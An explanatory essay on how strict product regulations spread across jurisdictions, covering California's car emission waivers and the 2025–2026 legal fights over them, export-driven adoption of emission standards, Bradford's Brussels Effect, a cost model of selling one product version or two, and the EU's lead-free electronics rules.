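*S* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + *w*₃*y*₃ + …

Each *w* is the value of the country's car and parts exports to one foreign market, and each *y* is that market's grade, which could go up to 5. A country that sells $2 billion of cars to a Euro 4 market and $1 billion to a market without standards scores 8. If it sold all $3 billion to the Euro 4 market, it would score 12.

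They found that countries with higher scores tended to have stricter standards. Across 112 countries, after allowing for income and the number of cars on the road, an increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of having a standard one grade stricter by 90.2%. For a country with an even chance of having the stricter standard, that increase would raise the chance to about 66%. General openness to trade made no measurable difference, which suggests that the effect comes from selling cars to strict markets in particular.

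Foreign investment in the car industry had a similar but weaker effect. A one-standard-deviation increase raised the odds by 44.7%. This fits the idea that multinational carmakers lobby for rules they can already meet and local firms can't. But the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for general openness to trade and investment. It was also absent when they followed countries from 1993 to 2008, although their investment data had many gaps. The export effect persisted in both cases.

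The score rises with the amount a country exports as well as with the strictness of its export markets, so a country that sells $6 billion of cars to Euro 2 markets also scores 12. The result could therefore partly reflect the advanced industries and capable regulators that big car exporters have. Perkins and Neumayer got similar results with another version of the score that better separates export volume from strictness.

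The causation could also run the other way, with strict standards increasing exports. A rule in force in 2008 may have been in place for years, so it could have affected the 2003–2007 exports that are supposed to explain it. Following the same countries over time reduces this concern. Perkins and Neumayer found that a country's exports to strict markets in one year predicted its standards in the next, even after they accounted for its existing standard.

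Saikawa used data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000 to study when a country adopts its first comprehensive emission standard. The study drops each country once it has adopted a standard, so exports that the standard later generates can't affect the result. In a typical year, about 1% of the remaining countries adopted one.

Countries that sent more of their car exports to markets with standards were more likely to adopt them. The estimates imply that a rise of 25 percentage points in that share increases the odds of adoption by a little over half, which would raise a 1% chance of adopting in a given year to about 1.6%. A rise from none to all of a country's car exports would raise the same 1% chance to nearly 6%. These small yearly chances add up over two decades. The relationship also held when Saikawa looked only at developing countries.

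Saikawa argues that competitors matter as well as customers. If other exporters adopt clean technology, a carmaker may do the same to avoid losing sales, and then lobby for a law at home. Saikawa found that countries were more likely to adopt standards if they had a weaker export position, measured by how many markets they exported to and how large their share was in each. The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker because the measure doesn't include whether a country's competitors had adopted standards.

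Countries were also more likely to adopt standards as the number of adopters worldwide grew, and if they belonged to more international environmental organisations. Foreign aid made no measurable difference, and neither did carbon dioxide emissions from transport, which Saikawa used as a stand-in for air pollution from cars. Governments may have been copying one another or learning from experts while exporters lobbied them.

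Both studies found that countries that sell to strict markets tend to adopt strict rules, which supports the beginning and end of Vogel's argument, but neither measured whether exporters lobbied for those rules. Perkins and Neumayer list several other explanations for the same pattern. A government might follow the example of its main customers, or tighten its standards to make its carmakers more competitive abroad. Campaigners might point out that local factories already make cleaner cars for foreigners. Saikawa's interviews in China are the most direct evidence that exporters asked for the rules, but they cover only one country.

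Standards can also rise without becoming the same everywhere. Carmakers often design a model for a group of countries with similar incomes, and Perkins and Neumayer expect standards to rise towards the strictest in that group, which may be well below the EU's. The ten essays that Vogel and Kagan collected in their follow-up to *Trading up* found both movement towards stricter standards and continuing differences between countries.

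### Other policies and newer studies

Results for other environmental policies are more mixed. Perkins and Neumayer review one study of 48 countries in which those more open to trade had stricter limits on lead in petrol. But research on 24 mostly European countries found only ambiguous evidence that trade made their environmental policies more alike, and common institutions had more influence. These studies counted trade with every partner, whether its rules were strict or lax, so they could easily have missed the effect Vogel described.

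More recent research has mostly studied how policies spread, without testing for pressure from exporters. Das, Linsenmeier and Schwerhoff (2024), in *Climate policy diffusion across US states*, found that climate policies for the energy sector spread more widely than other climate policies. But a rule on how a state generates its electricity doesn't stop manufacturers elsewhere from selling their goods there, so Vogel's mechanism is unlikely to explain much of that wider spread.

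Governments also follow one another into environmental treaties. Ronald Davies and Helen Naughton, whose work Millimet reviews, studied 110 agreements and 139 countries between 1980 and 1999. When a country's neighbours joined 10% more agreements, the country itself joined about 1.5% more. Countries responded mainly to members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Car standards may also have spread to poorer countries partly because governments followed rich countries' example, whether or not their own carmakers stood to gain.

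## California's car emission standards and the law behind them

Vogel named the California effect after the state's car emission standards, which have needed federal permission since 1967. Congress barred other states from writing their own limits for new cars but later let them copy California's. In 2025, Congress cancelled the permission for California's newest rules.

### Why California went first

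Research in the 1950s linked Southern California's smog to the region's growing number of cars, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Layers of warm air made the smog worse by often trapping pollution near the ground. California began statewide controls in 1957. In 1966 it limited hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars, which the consultancy MJB&A (2018) describes as the first tailpipe standards anywhere. Politics also favored regulation, according to Vogel's *California Greenin'* (2018), because Los Angeles business leaders saw smog as a threat to the region's growth and supported pollution control, while the companies that would have to redesign their cars were mostly based in Michigan.

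Congress first authorised federal car standards in 1965. By 1967 several other states were preparing to follow California with standards of their own, and carmakers told Congress that they needed a single national standard. Congress agreed and prohibited states from setting emission standards for new cars.

California's members of Congress won an exception, now in section 209 of the Clean Air Act. It requires the federal government to waive the prohibition for any state that had adopted such standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. According to a Senate report quoted by the National Research Council, an industry facing "only one potential variation" could keep its costs down. George Murphy, a senator from California, argued that the state would also test new controls for the benefit of the whole country.

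California has to apply for a waiver for each new set of standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant it unless the agency finds one of three faults:

- California was arbitrary in deciding that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones.
- The state doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- They conflict with another section of the Act, which gives carmakers time to develop the necessary technology.

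Until 1977, each California standard had to be at least as protective as its federal equivalent. Congress relaxed this rule because a tight limit on one pollutant can make another harder to control. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one outright, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

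### Two standards for fifty states

By 1977 many states were missing federal deadlines for cleaner air, and they asked for the right to use California's standards. Congress granted it in section 177, on two main conditions. A state's standards must be identical to ones for which California has a waiver, and both California and the other state must adopt them at least two years before the model year they first apply to. A state can't write its own standard, even one between the federal and Californian limits.

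Carmakers therefore face at most two standards, however many states adopt California's rules. The committee that drafted section 177 expected little extra burden, since manufacturers had to build cars for California anyway. In 1990 Congress also barred those states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the Californian car and the federal one.

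The federal standard is a floor for California, but both a floor and a ceiling for any other state that doesn't adopt California's standard. Because other states can choose only between these two standards, the number that chose California's is hard to interpret. A state may have thought California's limits ideal, or merely better than the federal ones.

Each state that adopts California's standard also gives carmakers more reason to sell the Californian car everywhere. Suppose a company sells 1 million cars a year in the United States. A Californian car costs it $100 more to build than a federal one, and keeping two versions costs $70 million a year. If only California has the strict standard, and Californians buy 100,000 of the cars, upgrading the other 900,000 would cost $90 million, so the company keeps both versions. If enough states adopt the standard for it to cover 400,000 cars, upgrading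 the remaining 600,000 would cost only $60 million. The company would then save money by dropping the federal version, and buyers would get cleaner cars even in states that hadn't adopted the standard.

By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, estimated that states following the standards accounted for 39.7% of new cars and light trucks registered in the country and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles, figures that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites.

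### How the low-emission programme spread

In 1990 the Air Resources Board approved its low-emission vehicle programme. It let carmakers sell a mix of cleaner and dirtier models instead of making every car meet the same limit, but the average emissions of all the cars they sold in California had to stay under a cap that fell almost every year. For passenger cars, the cap on organic gases that help form smog fell from 0.25 grams per mile for 1994 models to 0.073 for 2000 models and 0.062 for 2003 models, according to the National Research Council.

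New York and Massachusetts copied California's low-emission vehicle programme in the early 1990s, and other north-eastern states considered doing so. The programme required large carmakers to make 2% of their Californian sales zero-emission vehicles from 1998, which in practice meant battery-electric cars. By 1996 it was clear that the batteries wouldn't be ready. The California Air Resources Board dropped the quota for 1998 to 2002, and in exchange the seven largest carmakers agreed to sell low-emission cars nationwide several years before federal law could have required it.

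The EPA turned this promise into the National Low Emission Vehicle programme, which began with 1999 models in the north-east and covered the rest of the country from 2001. Its average limit of 0.075 grams per mile was almost exactly the one California had set for 2000. New federal standards followed for 2004 models, the same year California began phasing in its own second round.

Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, counted at least nine rounds of California standards since the 1960s, with federal standards typically following within a year or two. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, California cut the permitted emissions of three main pollutants by more than 90%.

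Law professor Ann Carlson calls the arrangement "iterative federalism". Federal law gives one state the power to regulate and requires it to meet national air quality targets, and the federal government then draws on what the state learns. Carlson argues that this also produced California's later climate rules, because the state would not have had the authority or expertise to write them without the federal role. California supplied the ambition, but without the waiver it would have had no car standards for others to copy.

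The carmakers played a different role here from the exporters in Vogel's argument. German carmakers in the 1980s wanted strict European standards partly because some of their rivals couldn't easily meet them. All the big manufacturers in the American market sold cars in California, so a national version of its standards gave none of them much advantage over the others. They stood to gain simpler production and relief from electric car quotas.

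California's standards weren't always worth copying immediately. When the board set the electric car quota in 1990, it expected that by 2000 an electric car would cost about $1,350 more than a conventional one, because of the batteries. By 2000 its staff put the difference at about $20,000. General Motors had spent an estimated $1 billion developing zero-emission vehicles. The quota probably helped battery research, which later benefited hybrids, but a national quota on the same timetable would have been a much more expensive mistake. Carlson sees this as an advantage of letting one state experiment first.

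A sales quota is harder to copy than a limit on exhaust fumes. If California requires 250 fuel-cell cars and another state copies the rule, carmakers might have to build many more than 250. The California Air Resources Board dealt with this in 2003 by letting a fuel-cell car in any state that had adopted the quota count towards California's total, and a car in California count towards those states' totals.

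### When the EPA refused

In 2002 California's legislature told the Air Resources Board to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The resulting standards were to start with 2009 models and cut emissions by nearly 30% by 2016, according to a paper published by the Federalist Society. About 13 other states had adopted them by January 2009 (Legal Planet, *A Wavering Federal Policy on Climate Change?*, 2009).

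The states that had adopted California's greenhouse-gas standards could not enforce them, because in December 2007 the EPA had refused California a waiver, the only outright refusal in the programme's history. Carmakers were also fighting the standards in court. The EPA granted the waiver in July 2009, after a change of president. The federal government then wrote greenhouse-gas standards for 2012 to 2016 models that brought the whole country to about California's level by the 2016 model year, and California agreed to accept cars that met them.

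The same Californian rule had no legal force in 2008 but helped to set national policy two years later, because the EPA's leadership had changed. The rule's contents and the size of California's market had stayed much the same.

### What carmakers sold outside California

Carmakers built some cars to meet only the federal standard, contrary to the popular account that they built every car to California's specification. Manufacturers called these "49-state cars", and dealers couldn't sell them new in California. Congress referred to the "49-state Federal vehicle" when it banned third vehicles in 1990. According to BimmerLife, a magazine for BMW owners, having two versions complicated the work of repair shops.

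In December 2000 the California Air Resources Board required carmakers to sell the federal version of a model in California if it met stricter emission limits than the Californian version (California Air Resources Board, 2019). The board would have had no reason to require this if each model had come in only one version.

The gap has narrowed since, as federal standards caught up and more states copied California's. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that many companies have been willing to make all their vehicles meet California's standards, even where these are stricter than federal ones. Yet Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* still describes a system in which manufacturers can build either "federal cars" or "California cars". The best reading is that a de facto effect exists for some companies and standards, but separate versions were common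 for decades.

Standards based on averages make the question harder, because a company can comply by changing which cars it sends where. It might sell the same electric car in every state but send most of them to California to meet its quota. Treating the states differently would cost it almost nothing, and drivers elsewhere would see little change.

California's rules can make cars dirtier in other states if a federal average covers the whole country. Suppose a company sells 40 cars in states with California's standard and 60 elsewhere, and federal law allows an average of 300 grams of carbon dioxide per mile across all 100. If California's standard lowers the average for the 40 cars to 270, the other 60 can average 320 and the company still complies with federal law. The higher emissions elsewhere then offset some of the benefit in the states with California's standard. This can happen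 only while the federal standard is what limits the company's emissions in the other states, so tightening it to match California's removes the problem.

Carmakers have sometimes followed California's standards when federal law no longer required it. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the waiver for California's greenhouse-gas standards and electric car quotas. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made agreements with California to keep cutting emissions anyway. They had already invested in cleaner fleets and expected demand for electric cars to grow, according to a later ruling quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. But General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court. The agreements were also contracts with a regulator that might regain its powers, as it did in 2022, so they are weak evidence that the companies would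 have complied because of costs alone.

### State rules that burden trade

Most state laws don't need a waiver, because no federal law displaces them. But the Constitution limits how much they can affect business in other states. It gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts infer from this that states can't discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can permit burdens that a state couldn't impose by itself, so the waiver also helps protect California's car standards from challenges under the doctrine.

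The leading recent case is about California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018. It bans the sale of pork in the state if the pig's mother had less than 24 square feet of space. California eats about 13% of the country's pork but produces hardly any of it, so almost all the farmers affected are in other states. The proposition regulates how pork is produced by restricting its sale, much like the European ban on fur from leg-hold traps.

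The pork industry sued, and lost in the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It mainly argued that a state can't pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders, even if the law treats local and outside firms alike. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary state laws affect what people do elsewhere, and he read the older cases as mainly concerned with states that favour their own businesses.

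The industry also argued that the costs to interstate trade far exceeded any benefit to Californians. It lost this argument five to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Three of the five thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the industry hadn't shown a substantial burden on interstate trade. Six of the nine justices kept the test that balances a law's burden on trade against its benefits, so a law with higher costs or a weaker purpose could still fail it.

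Chief Justice John Roberts, who would have let the case go ahead, emphasised the pork industry's claim that its supply chain made separate production impractical. Packers cut up a pig and sell the parts in many states, so it is hard to raise only the Californian share differently. Producers complained that the cost of differentiation meant they had to follow California's rule for customers everywhere. A state rule with a strong de facto effect is therefore easier to attack in court, although this attack failed.

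### The 2025 disapproval and its aftermath

Opponents of California's car standards turned to Congress instead. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a simple majority in each house can cancel a federal agency's new rule if the president agrees, and senators can't filibuster the vote. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

For decades the EPA had treated its waivers as decisions on individual applications, to which the Congressional Review Act doesn't apply. In February 2025 it relabelled three of them as rules and sent them to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, said that waivers weren't rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. Congress voted to cancel the three waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025.

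The best known of the three resolutions covered Advanced Clean Cars II, which required 35% of new cars sold in California to be electric, plug-in hybrid or hydrogen-powered in 2026. The share was to rise to 68% in 2030 and 100% in 2035, according to Engadget's *EPA gives thumbs up to California's new gas-powered car sale ban*. The other two covered rules on sales of cleaner trucks and on nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy engines. Because section 177 lets states copy only standards for which California has a waiver, the resolutions also removed the legal basis for other states' copies.

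California and ten states that had copied at least one of these rules sued on the day Trump signed (Climate Case Chart, *California v. United States*). At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that their argument was legally untested but also saw "some irregularity" in what Congress had done (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). The case was still pending in September.

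The EPA then targeted older waivers. On 12 June 2026 it sent Congress four more, including the 2009 greenhouse-gas waiver and the one for the first Advanced Clean Cars programme, and it sent another two in July. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Reichmuth (2026) explains in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)* that the EPA targeted standards carmakers already meet because California could fall back on them if it lost the newer ones.

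This time California won the first ruling. On 2 September 2026 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington ordered the EPA to stop treating the first four waivers as rules while the case continues. The administration has appealed, arguing that the court intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups filed their own arguments in early November.

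Meanwhile, the federal standards have largely disappeared. The EPA has repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles and proposed a two-year delay to its newest limits on other pollutants, according to the California Attorney General's July 2026 release *Attorney General Bonta, California Air Resources Board Call on EPA*. California and other states are challenging the repeal. In September, the Transportation Department cut the fuel-economy requirement for 2031 models from 50.4 to 34.9 miles per gallon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lower mileage standards, higher pump costs* (2026). Grist calls the cut largely symbolic because Congress had already abolished the penalties for missing the requirement.

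In September 2025 the California Air Resources Board issued emergency rules to keep the state's earlier standards in force while the courts decide on the newer ones. By November the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a carmakers' association, was commenting on a plan to make the emergency rules permanent. The earlier standards don't require further cuts in greenhouse gases, but they may stop carmakers from undoing the cuts they have already made. Governor Gavin Newsom has also ordered work on a successor to Advanced Clean Cars II, and that successor would need a waiver too.

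In a separate lawsuit, the Trump administration argues that limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions are really fuel-economy standards, which only the federal government may set. Lower courts have rejected that argument, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. A federal victory would threaten all of California's greenhouse-gas standards for cars, including those with valid waivers.

Carmakers have mostly kept quiet about whether they would meet the cancelled requirements if a court restored them. Some welcomed the looser federal standards. Electric car sales fell sharply after the administration ended policies that supported them, but hybrids reached a record 16% of passenger vehicle sales by the summer of 2026. General Motors president Mark Reuss said the company was moving more slowly on electric cars but would stay in the business because "the whole world is moving that way". If companies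 do keep selling cleaner cars, customer demand and foreign markets may be a bigger reason than California's rules.

The states that copied California's standards haven't all reacted the same way. Virginia's governor announced in 2024 that the state would stop following California's car standards at the end of that year. Vermont's governor paused enforcement of the electric car and truck quotas in May 2025, but Vermont was one of the ten states that sued with California the next month.

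## The Brussels Effect and the cost of keeping two versions

Virginia could stop following California's car standards, but governments have less control over rules that spread through the market. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that EU rules spread this way in fields including competition law, health and the environment. The article and a 2020 book with the same title list five conditions for this: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict standards, "inelastic" targets and "non-divisibility".

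### Bradford's five conditions

The regulated market has to be large compared with firms' sales elsewhere, or firms may leave it instead of complying. The EU's directive on scrapped cars, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals, influenced Korean and Japanese manufacturers with many European customers. It made almost no difference to American carmakers, which Bradford says sold virtually no cars to the EU.

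Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. If a regulator lacks it, exporters can ignore the rules and keep their customers. In 2014, Bradford gave energy policy and corporate taxation as examples of areas where the EU lacked this capacity and had little influence abroad, because the member states had kept their powers.

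The standards must also be strict, because a firm that wants a single product will design it for its most demanding market. As Almada (2025) points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, complying with the EU's rule won't be enough in a country that requires more. After the energy company Enron collapsed, for instance, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which many people regarded as the world's strictest corporate governance law. The EU's more permissive rules therefore couldn't become the global standard.

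Inelastic targets are those that can't easily move to escape a rule, such as consumers. Capital can move easily, so if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could trade in other financial centres. Sarbanes-Oxley may have had the same problem. Scholars disagree about whether it raised standards worldwide or led foreign companies to list their shares outside the United States.

These four conditions let a jurisdiction control only what foreign firms do in its own market. The rule spreads to other markets only if firms find it impossible or too expensive to treat that market separately, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. An American farmer could grow EU-approved genetically modified crops for Europe and other modified crops for buyers at home. But the farmer would have to stop pollen drifting between the fields and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some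 farmers avoid the trouble by growing only what the EU has approved.

Labour rules don't spread this way, because a company saves little by treating all its employees alike. It can give its European staff the holidays EU law requires and give its other employees fewer. Region codes also make it easy for distributors to sell different versions of a DVD in different parts of the world.

Bradford also counts cases in which the law makes division impossible. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American regulators had cleared. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the EU's decision ended the deal everywhere. But the companies were obeying a legally binding order, which makes this an example of extraterritorial law rather than a de facto effect.

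### Leave, split or sell one version

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to sell one version of its product or two. It sells 1 million units a year in a strict market and 3 million in a lax one. It earns $100 on each unit before compliance, which costs $20 a unit. Customers in the lax market won't pay more for a compliant product, and keeping a separate version for them costs $80 million a year.

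If the firm sells only the strict version, it earns $80 on each of 4 million units, or $320 million. If it keeps two versions, it earns $80 million in the strict market and $300 million in the lax one, but pays $80 million for the separate version, which leaves $300 million. If it abandons the strict market, it also earns $300 million. It therefore sells the strict version everywhere.

A cheaper second version or a lower margin changes the result. The table shows profits in millions of dollars, with the best choice in bold:

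| | One strict version | Two versions | Leave the strict market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margin $100, separate version $80 million** | **320** | 300 | 300 |
| **Margin $100, separate version $30 million** | 320 | **350** | 300 |
| **Margin $60, separate version $80 million** | 160 | 140 | **180** |

To see the general rule, let *S* and *L* be the numbers of units sold in the strict and lax markets, *m* the margin before compliance, *c* the compliance cost per unit, and *F* the cost of keeping a separate version. The three profits are:

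- One strict version: (*S* + *L*)(*m* − *c*)
- Two versions: *S*(*m* − *c*) + *Lm* − *F*
- Leave: *Lm*

If a second version cost nothing to keep, the firm would earn *S*(*m* − *c*) + *Lm*. Selling one strict version earns *Lc* less than that, keeping two versions earns *F* less, and leaving earns *S*(*m* − *c*) less. The firm chooses whichever loss is smallest, so the strict rule spreads to the lax market when

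*Lc* < *F* and *Lc* < *S*(*m* − *c*)

In the table's first row, the firm loses $60 million by selling one version, $80 million by keeping two and $80 million by leaving the strict market. In the second row, it loses only $30 million by keeping two versions. In the third, the strict market is worth only $40 million to it, so the firm leaves.

Bradford's conditions fit into these inequalities. A large market raises *S*, inelastic targets keep *S* from shrinking, and non-divisibility means *F* is high. If the government can't enforce its rule, the firm has a fourth option of selling the old version everywhere and earning $400 million.

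A rule has to be stricter than the others to spread, but a stricter rule usually costs more to meet, which raises *c* and makes both inequalities harder to satisfy. If compliance cost $30 a unit in the first row, one version would earn $280 million, two would earn $290 million, and the firm would do best to leave.

*c* includes only costs that rise with the number of units. If complying takes a single expensive redesign, a firm that wants to stay in the strict market has to pay for it anyway, and using the new design elsewhere may cost almost nothing.

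The size of the firm also matters. A firm with twice the sales in both markets would have to spend $120 million to upgrade its products in the lax market, so it would rather pay $80 million for a second version. Frankenreiter therefore predicts that, among firms that stay in the strict market, smaller ones are more likely to apply its standard everywhere. Frankenreiter predicts the same of firms that earn a larger share of their revenue in the strict market. The first prediction depends on *F* being similar for large and small firms, which may not be true if making two versions requires two sets of factories.

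### Lead-free electronics

In July 2006 the EU's Restriction of Hazardous Substances (RoHS) directive began to limit six substances in electrical equipment, including mercury, cadmium and lead. Manufacturers had long used tin-lead solder to attach components to circuit boards, and most had to find a substitute.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2011/65/EU* (2023) reports that multinational firms often applied the EU's limits to all their products because doing so lowered production costs. The Commission relied on Bradford's 2020 book and statements from business associations, so its evaluation is not independent support for Bradford's theory.

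Better evidence comes from defence and aerospace companies, which were exempt from RoHS and wanted to keep using leaded solder because they considered it more reliable. Many suppliers stopped making leaded parts anyway, because the remaining demand was too small to pay for a second production line, according to Electronic Design's *Defense And Aerospace Try To Get The Lead Back In*. The US Department of Defense bought less than 1% of the world's electronic components, according to *Lead Free Electronics pose reliability problems*, an article from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. In the example's terms, *L* was tiny and *F* was large. This is a clear de facto effect, because the rule reached buyers whom the law had deliberately left out.

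The EU isn't solely responsible, because other governments soon had similar rules. Japan's took effect in the same month as the EU's, China's in March 2007 and South Korea's in January 2008, according to IDE-JETRO's *Impact of Product-related Environmental Regulations (PRERs) on Policies in Asia*. Thailand followed in 2009 and Vietnam in 2012. Industry associations cited by the Commission count about 40 jurisdictions outside the EU with similar laws.

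The dates don't show whether manufacturers adopted the EU's limits first and then lobbied for them at home, as Bradford would expect. The EU adopted the directive in 2002, so manufacturers and foreign officials both had four years to prepare for it.

Foreign copies of the EU's RoHS rules also differ from the original. According to the British Retail Consortium's *Global RoHS legislation key differences and compliance challenges*, Japan mainly covers selected household appliances and computer equipment, while California focuses on lighting and electronic displays. Some countries still restrict only the original six substances, although the EU now restricts ten. These gaps matter less to buyers if manufacturers already build everything to the EU's limits.

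### Steel widgets and nested standards

Firms may sell a strict version everywhere for several reasons, and Frankenreiter argues that we should distinguish between them. A cost-based California effect occurs only when a firm applies the strictest standard it faces to all its customers because of the cost of offering different versions.

Frankenreiter gives the example of Widget Inc., the only maker of widgets in the neighbouring jurisdictions of Columbiana and East Atlantica. It makes them from a plastic that some people consider a health hazard. Steel widgets are harmless but more expensive, and have no other advantage. East Atlantica bans plastic widgets. Similar bills fail in Columbiana, where customers won't pay more for steel.

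Widget Inc. might sell steel widgets in East Atlantica and plastic ones in Columbiana, or it might stop selling in East Atlantica. But if equipping its factory for both materials costs too much, it will sell steel widgets in both places, and only this last response is a cost-based California effect.

Now suppose that many people in Columbiana would pay extra for steel widgets. Widget Inc. could sell them there at the higher price, even if making two kinds of widget cost nothing extra. Frankenreiter calls this voluntary compliance. Bradford includes similar cases in the Brussels Effect, such as firms that want a uniform global brand or don't want customers elsewhere to feel less protected than Europeans. The difference matters to customers, since a firm that sells steel widgets to meet demand can still offer plastic ones to people who prefer them, and can easily stop selling steel later.

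A foreign law can also encourage voluntary compliance. People in Columbiana might learn from it about a risk they hadn't considered. Or Widget Inc. might have to pay to design a steel widget because of the law, then find that it also sells well in Columbiana, where sales alone would never have justified the expense.

So far it has been obvious which standard is the strictest. Northland's 3-gram limit on stove smoke and Southland's 6-gram limit are nested, meaning that any stove that meets the first also meets the second. But suppose a third country, Westland, allows 6 grams of smoke and also limits how hot the stove's door can get. Northland's and Westland's standards aren't nested, because a stove that is clean enough for Northland may have a door that is too hot for Westland, and a stove that is legal in Westland may emit too much smoke for Northland. A manufacturer that wants to sell one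 model in all three countries has to meet both Northland's smoke limit and Westland's door limit.

The strictest standard is then a combination that no legislature has enacted. Southlanders get a stove that is better than any country requires, and they may pay for both improvements. Some requirements can't be combined. If Northland required stove doors to open to the left and Westland required them to open to the right, no single-door model could be legal in both.

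### Two lists of chemicals in cleaning products

California and New York came close to creating such a combination for cleaning products. In 2017 California passed the Cleaning Product Right to Know Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose certain chemicals. New York then began work on a disclosure rule of its own. Brannon and Kemp (2021), in *New York, California, and Cleaning Supplies*, compare California's law with the rule they expected from New York:

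| | California | New York (not final in spring 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| **Where manufacturers disclose** | Label and website | Website |
| **Chemicals of concern** | Those on 22 official lists, plus 34 by-products | All of California's and hundreds more, about 3,500 in total |
| **Disclose dioxane above** | 10 parts per million | 350 parts per trillion |

Dioxane is a by-product of making some common detergent ingredients, and the EPA classes it as a probable human carcinogen. New York's threshold for disclosing it is almost 29,000 times lower than California's.

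Complying with one state's rules doesn't guarantee complying with the other's, although New York's look stricter. A company that posted everything New York required on its website would still break California's law if it left the label blank, and one that met only California's requirements could omit hundreds of chemicals on New York's list. To sell the same bottle in both states, a company would need California's label and New York's web page.

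The parts of this combination would spread to other states for different reasons. Anyone in Ohio can read a web page written for New York, so extending that protection costs nothing. A company could print separate labels for California, but it would have to keep the bottles apart in its warehouses. Brannon and Kemp report that manufacturers prepared to follow California's rules for the whole American market.

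Dioxane is the hardest part. Chemists who had worked for the industry told Brannon and Kemp that no existing test could detect it at New York's threshold, and that companies would feel compelled to reduce it. One estimated that getting below even 10 parts per million would cost about $20 million for each plant that makes the detergent ingredient. This cost is mostly fixed, so once a plant has the equipment, treating everything it makes may be cheaper than keeping a separate supply for New York.

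Brannon and Kemp predicted that New York's rule would replace California's as the national standard. They oppose the rule, and their cost estimates come from people with experience on the industry's side. A court had struck down New York's first attempt in 2019 because the state hadn't followed its own rulemaking procedures. If the rule added a lot to the cost of every bottle, companies would have more reason to make a special product for New York or stop selling there.

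### Rules that neither firms nor customers want

Frankenreiter mainly objects that cost-based effects can override what people want. In the example, Widget Inc. and its customers in Columbiana prefer plastic widgets, and the legislature there has chosen not to ban them. Plastic widgets disappear from Columbiana anyway because of a law passed in East Atlantica, where Columbiana's residents have no vote.

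In the table's first row, the firm spends $60 million a year making its products in the lax market comply. If customers there value the improvement at $5 a unit, they gain $15 million, which is $45 million less than the firm spends. The strict market's legislators have little reason to worry about that difference. Their own residents may even gain, because the firm avoids the cost of a second version and might pass on some of the savings.

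Frankenreiter adds that the strictest rule is often an outlier. Suppose ten governments each try to find the best limit for a pollutant, and each makes some mistakes. If companies follow the strictest limit everywhere to avoid the cost of keeping two versions, they are following one that is probably too strict. Such mistakes also become harder to notice, because there are fewer places with different rules to compare.

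The American military's experience with solder illustrates the objection. Without lead, tin solder can grow thin strands called tin whiskers, which may cause a short circuit years later. Many phones won't last long enough for this to matter, but military aircraft stay in service for decades. Common lead-free solders also melt at 30 to 40 degrees Celsius higher than leaded ones, and NAVAIR warned that the extra heat could damage older parts during repairs.

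The problem remained in 2021. *DoD Faces Growing Risks from Reliance on Lead in Electronics* (Peters, 2021) quotes a manufacturer who had seen the conversion of lead-free parts back to leaded ones take more than eight weeks and more than double their cost. Peters runs an industry organisation with a government contract to work on the problem, which is a reason for some caution about the article's claims. The article also quotes Carol Handwerker, a materials engineer, who says lead-free solders are more reliable than leaded ones under some conditions. Part of the military's difficulty may therefore have come from its delay in testing them.

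A defender of cost-based effects can reply that people other than firms and their customers matter too. Lead in a circuit board does little harm to the phone's owner, but it can harm workers who take the phone apart and people who live near the dump. A buyer who won't pay extra for lead-free solder may be ignoring these people. If each unit sold in the lax market did $25 of harm to other people, the firm's $60 million would prevent $75 million of damage.

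This reply is strongest when the harm crosses borders. EU countries exported over 119,000 tonnes of electronic waste containing hazardous substances in 2019, according to the Commission, so what goes into a device in one country can harm people in another. If the harm stays in Columbiana, its own legislature could have banned plastic widgets, so we need a reason to think it got the balance wrong. Frankenreiter accepts that this can happen, for example because manufacturers are better organised than the people their products harm.

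The size of the benefit from RoHS is uncertain. The Commission believes the directive has protected health and the environment, but found it difficult to prove this with reliable figures. It also couldn't separate the costs of RoHS from those of other laws. Bob Ernst, who chaired a military council on ageing aircraft, complained to NAVAIR that RoHS exempted batteries, which accounted for almost 80% of the lead in landfills.

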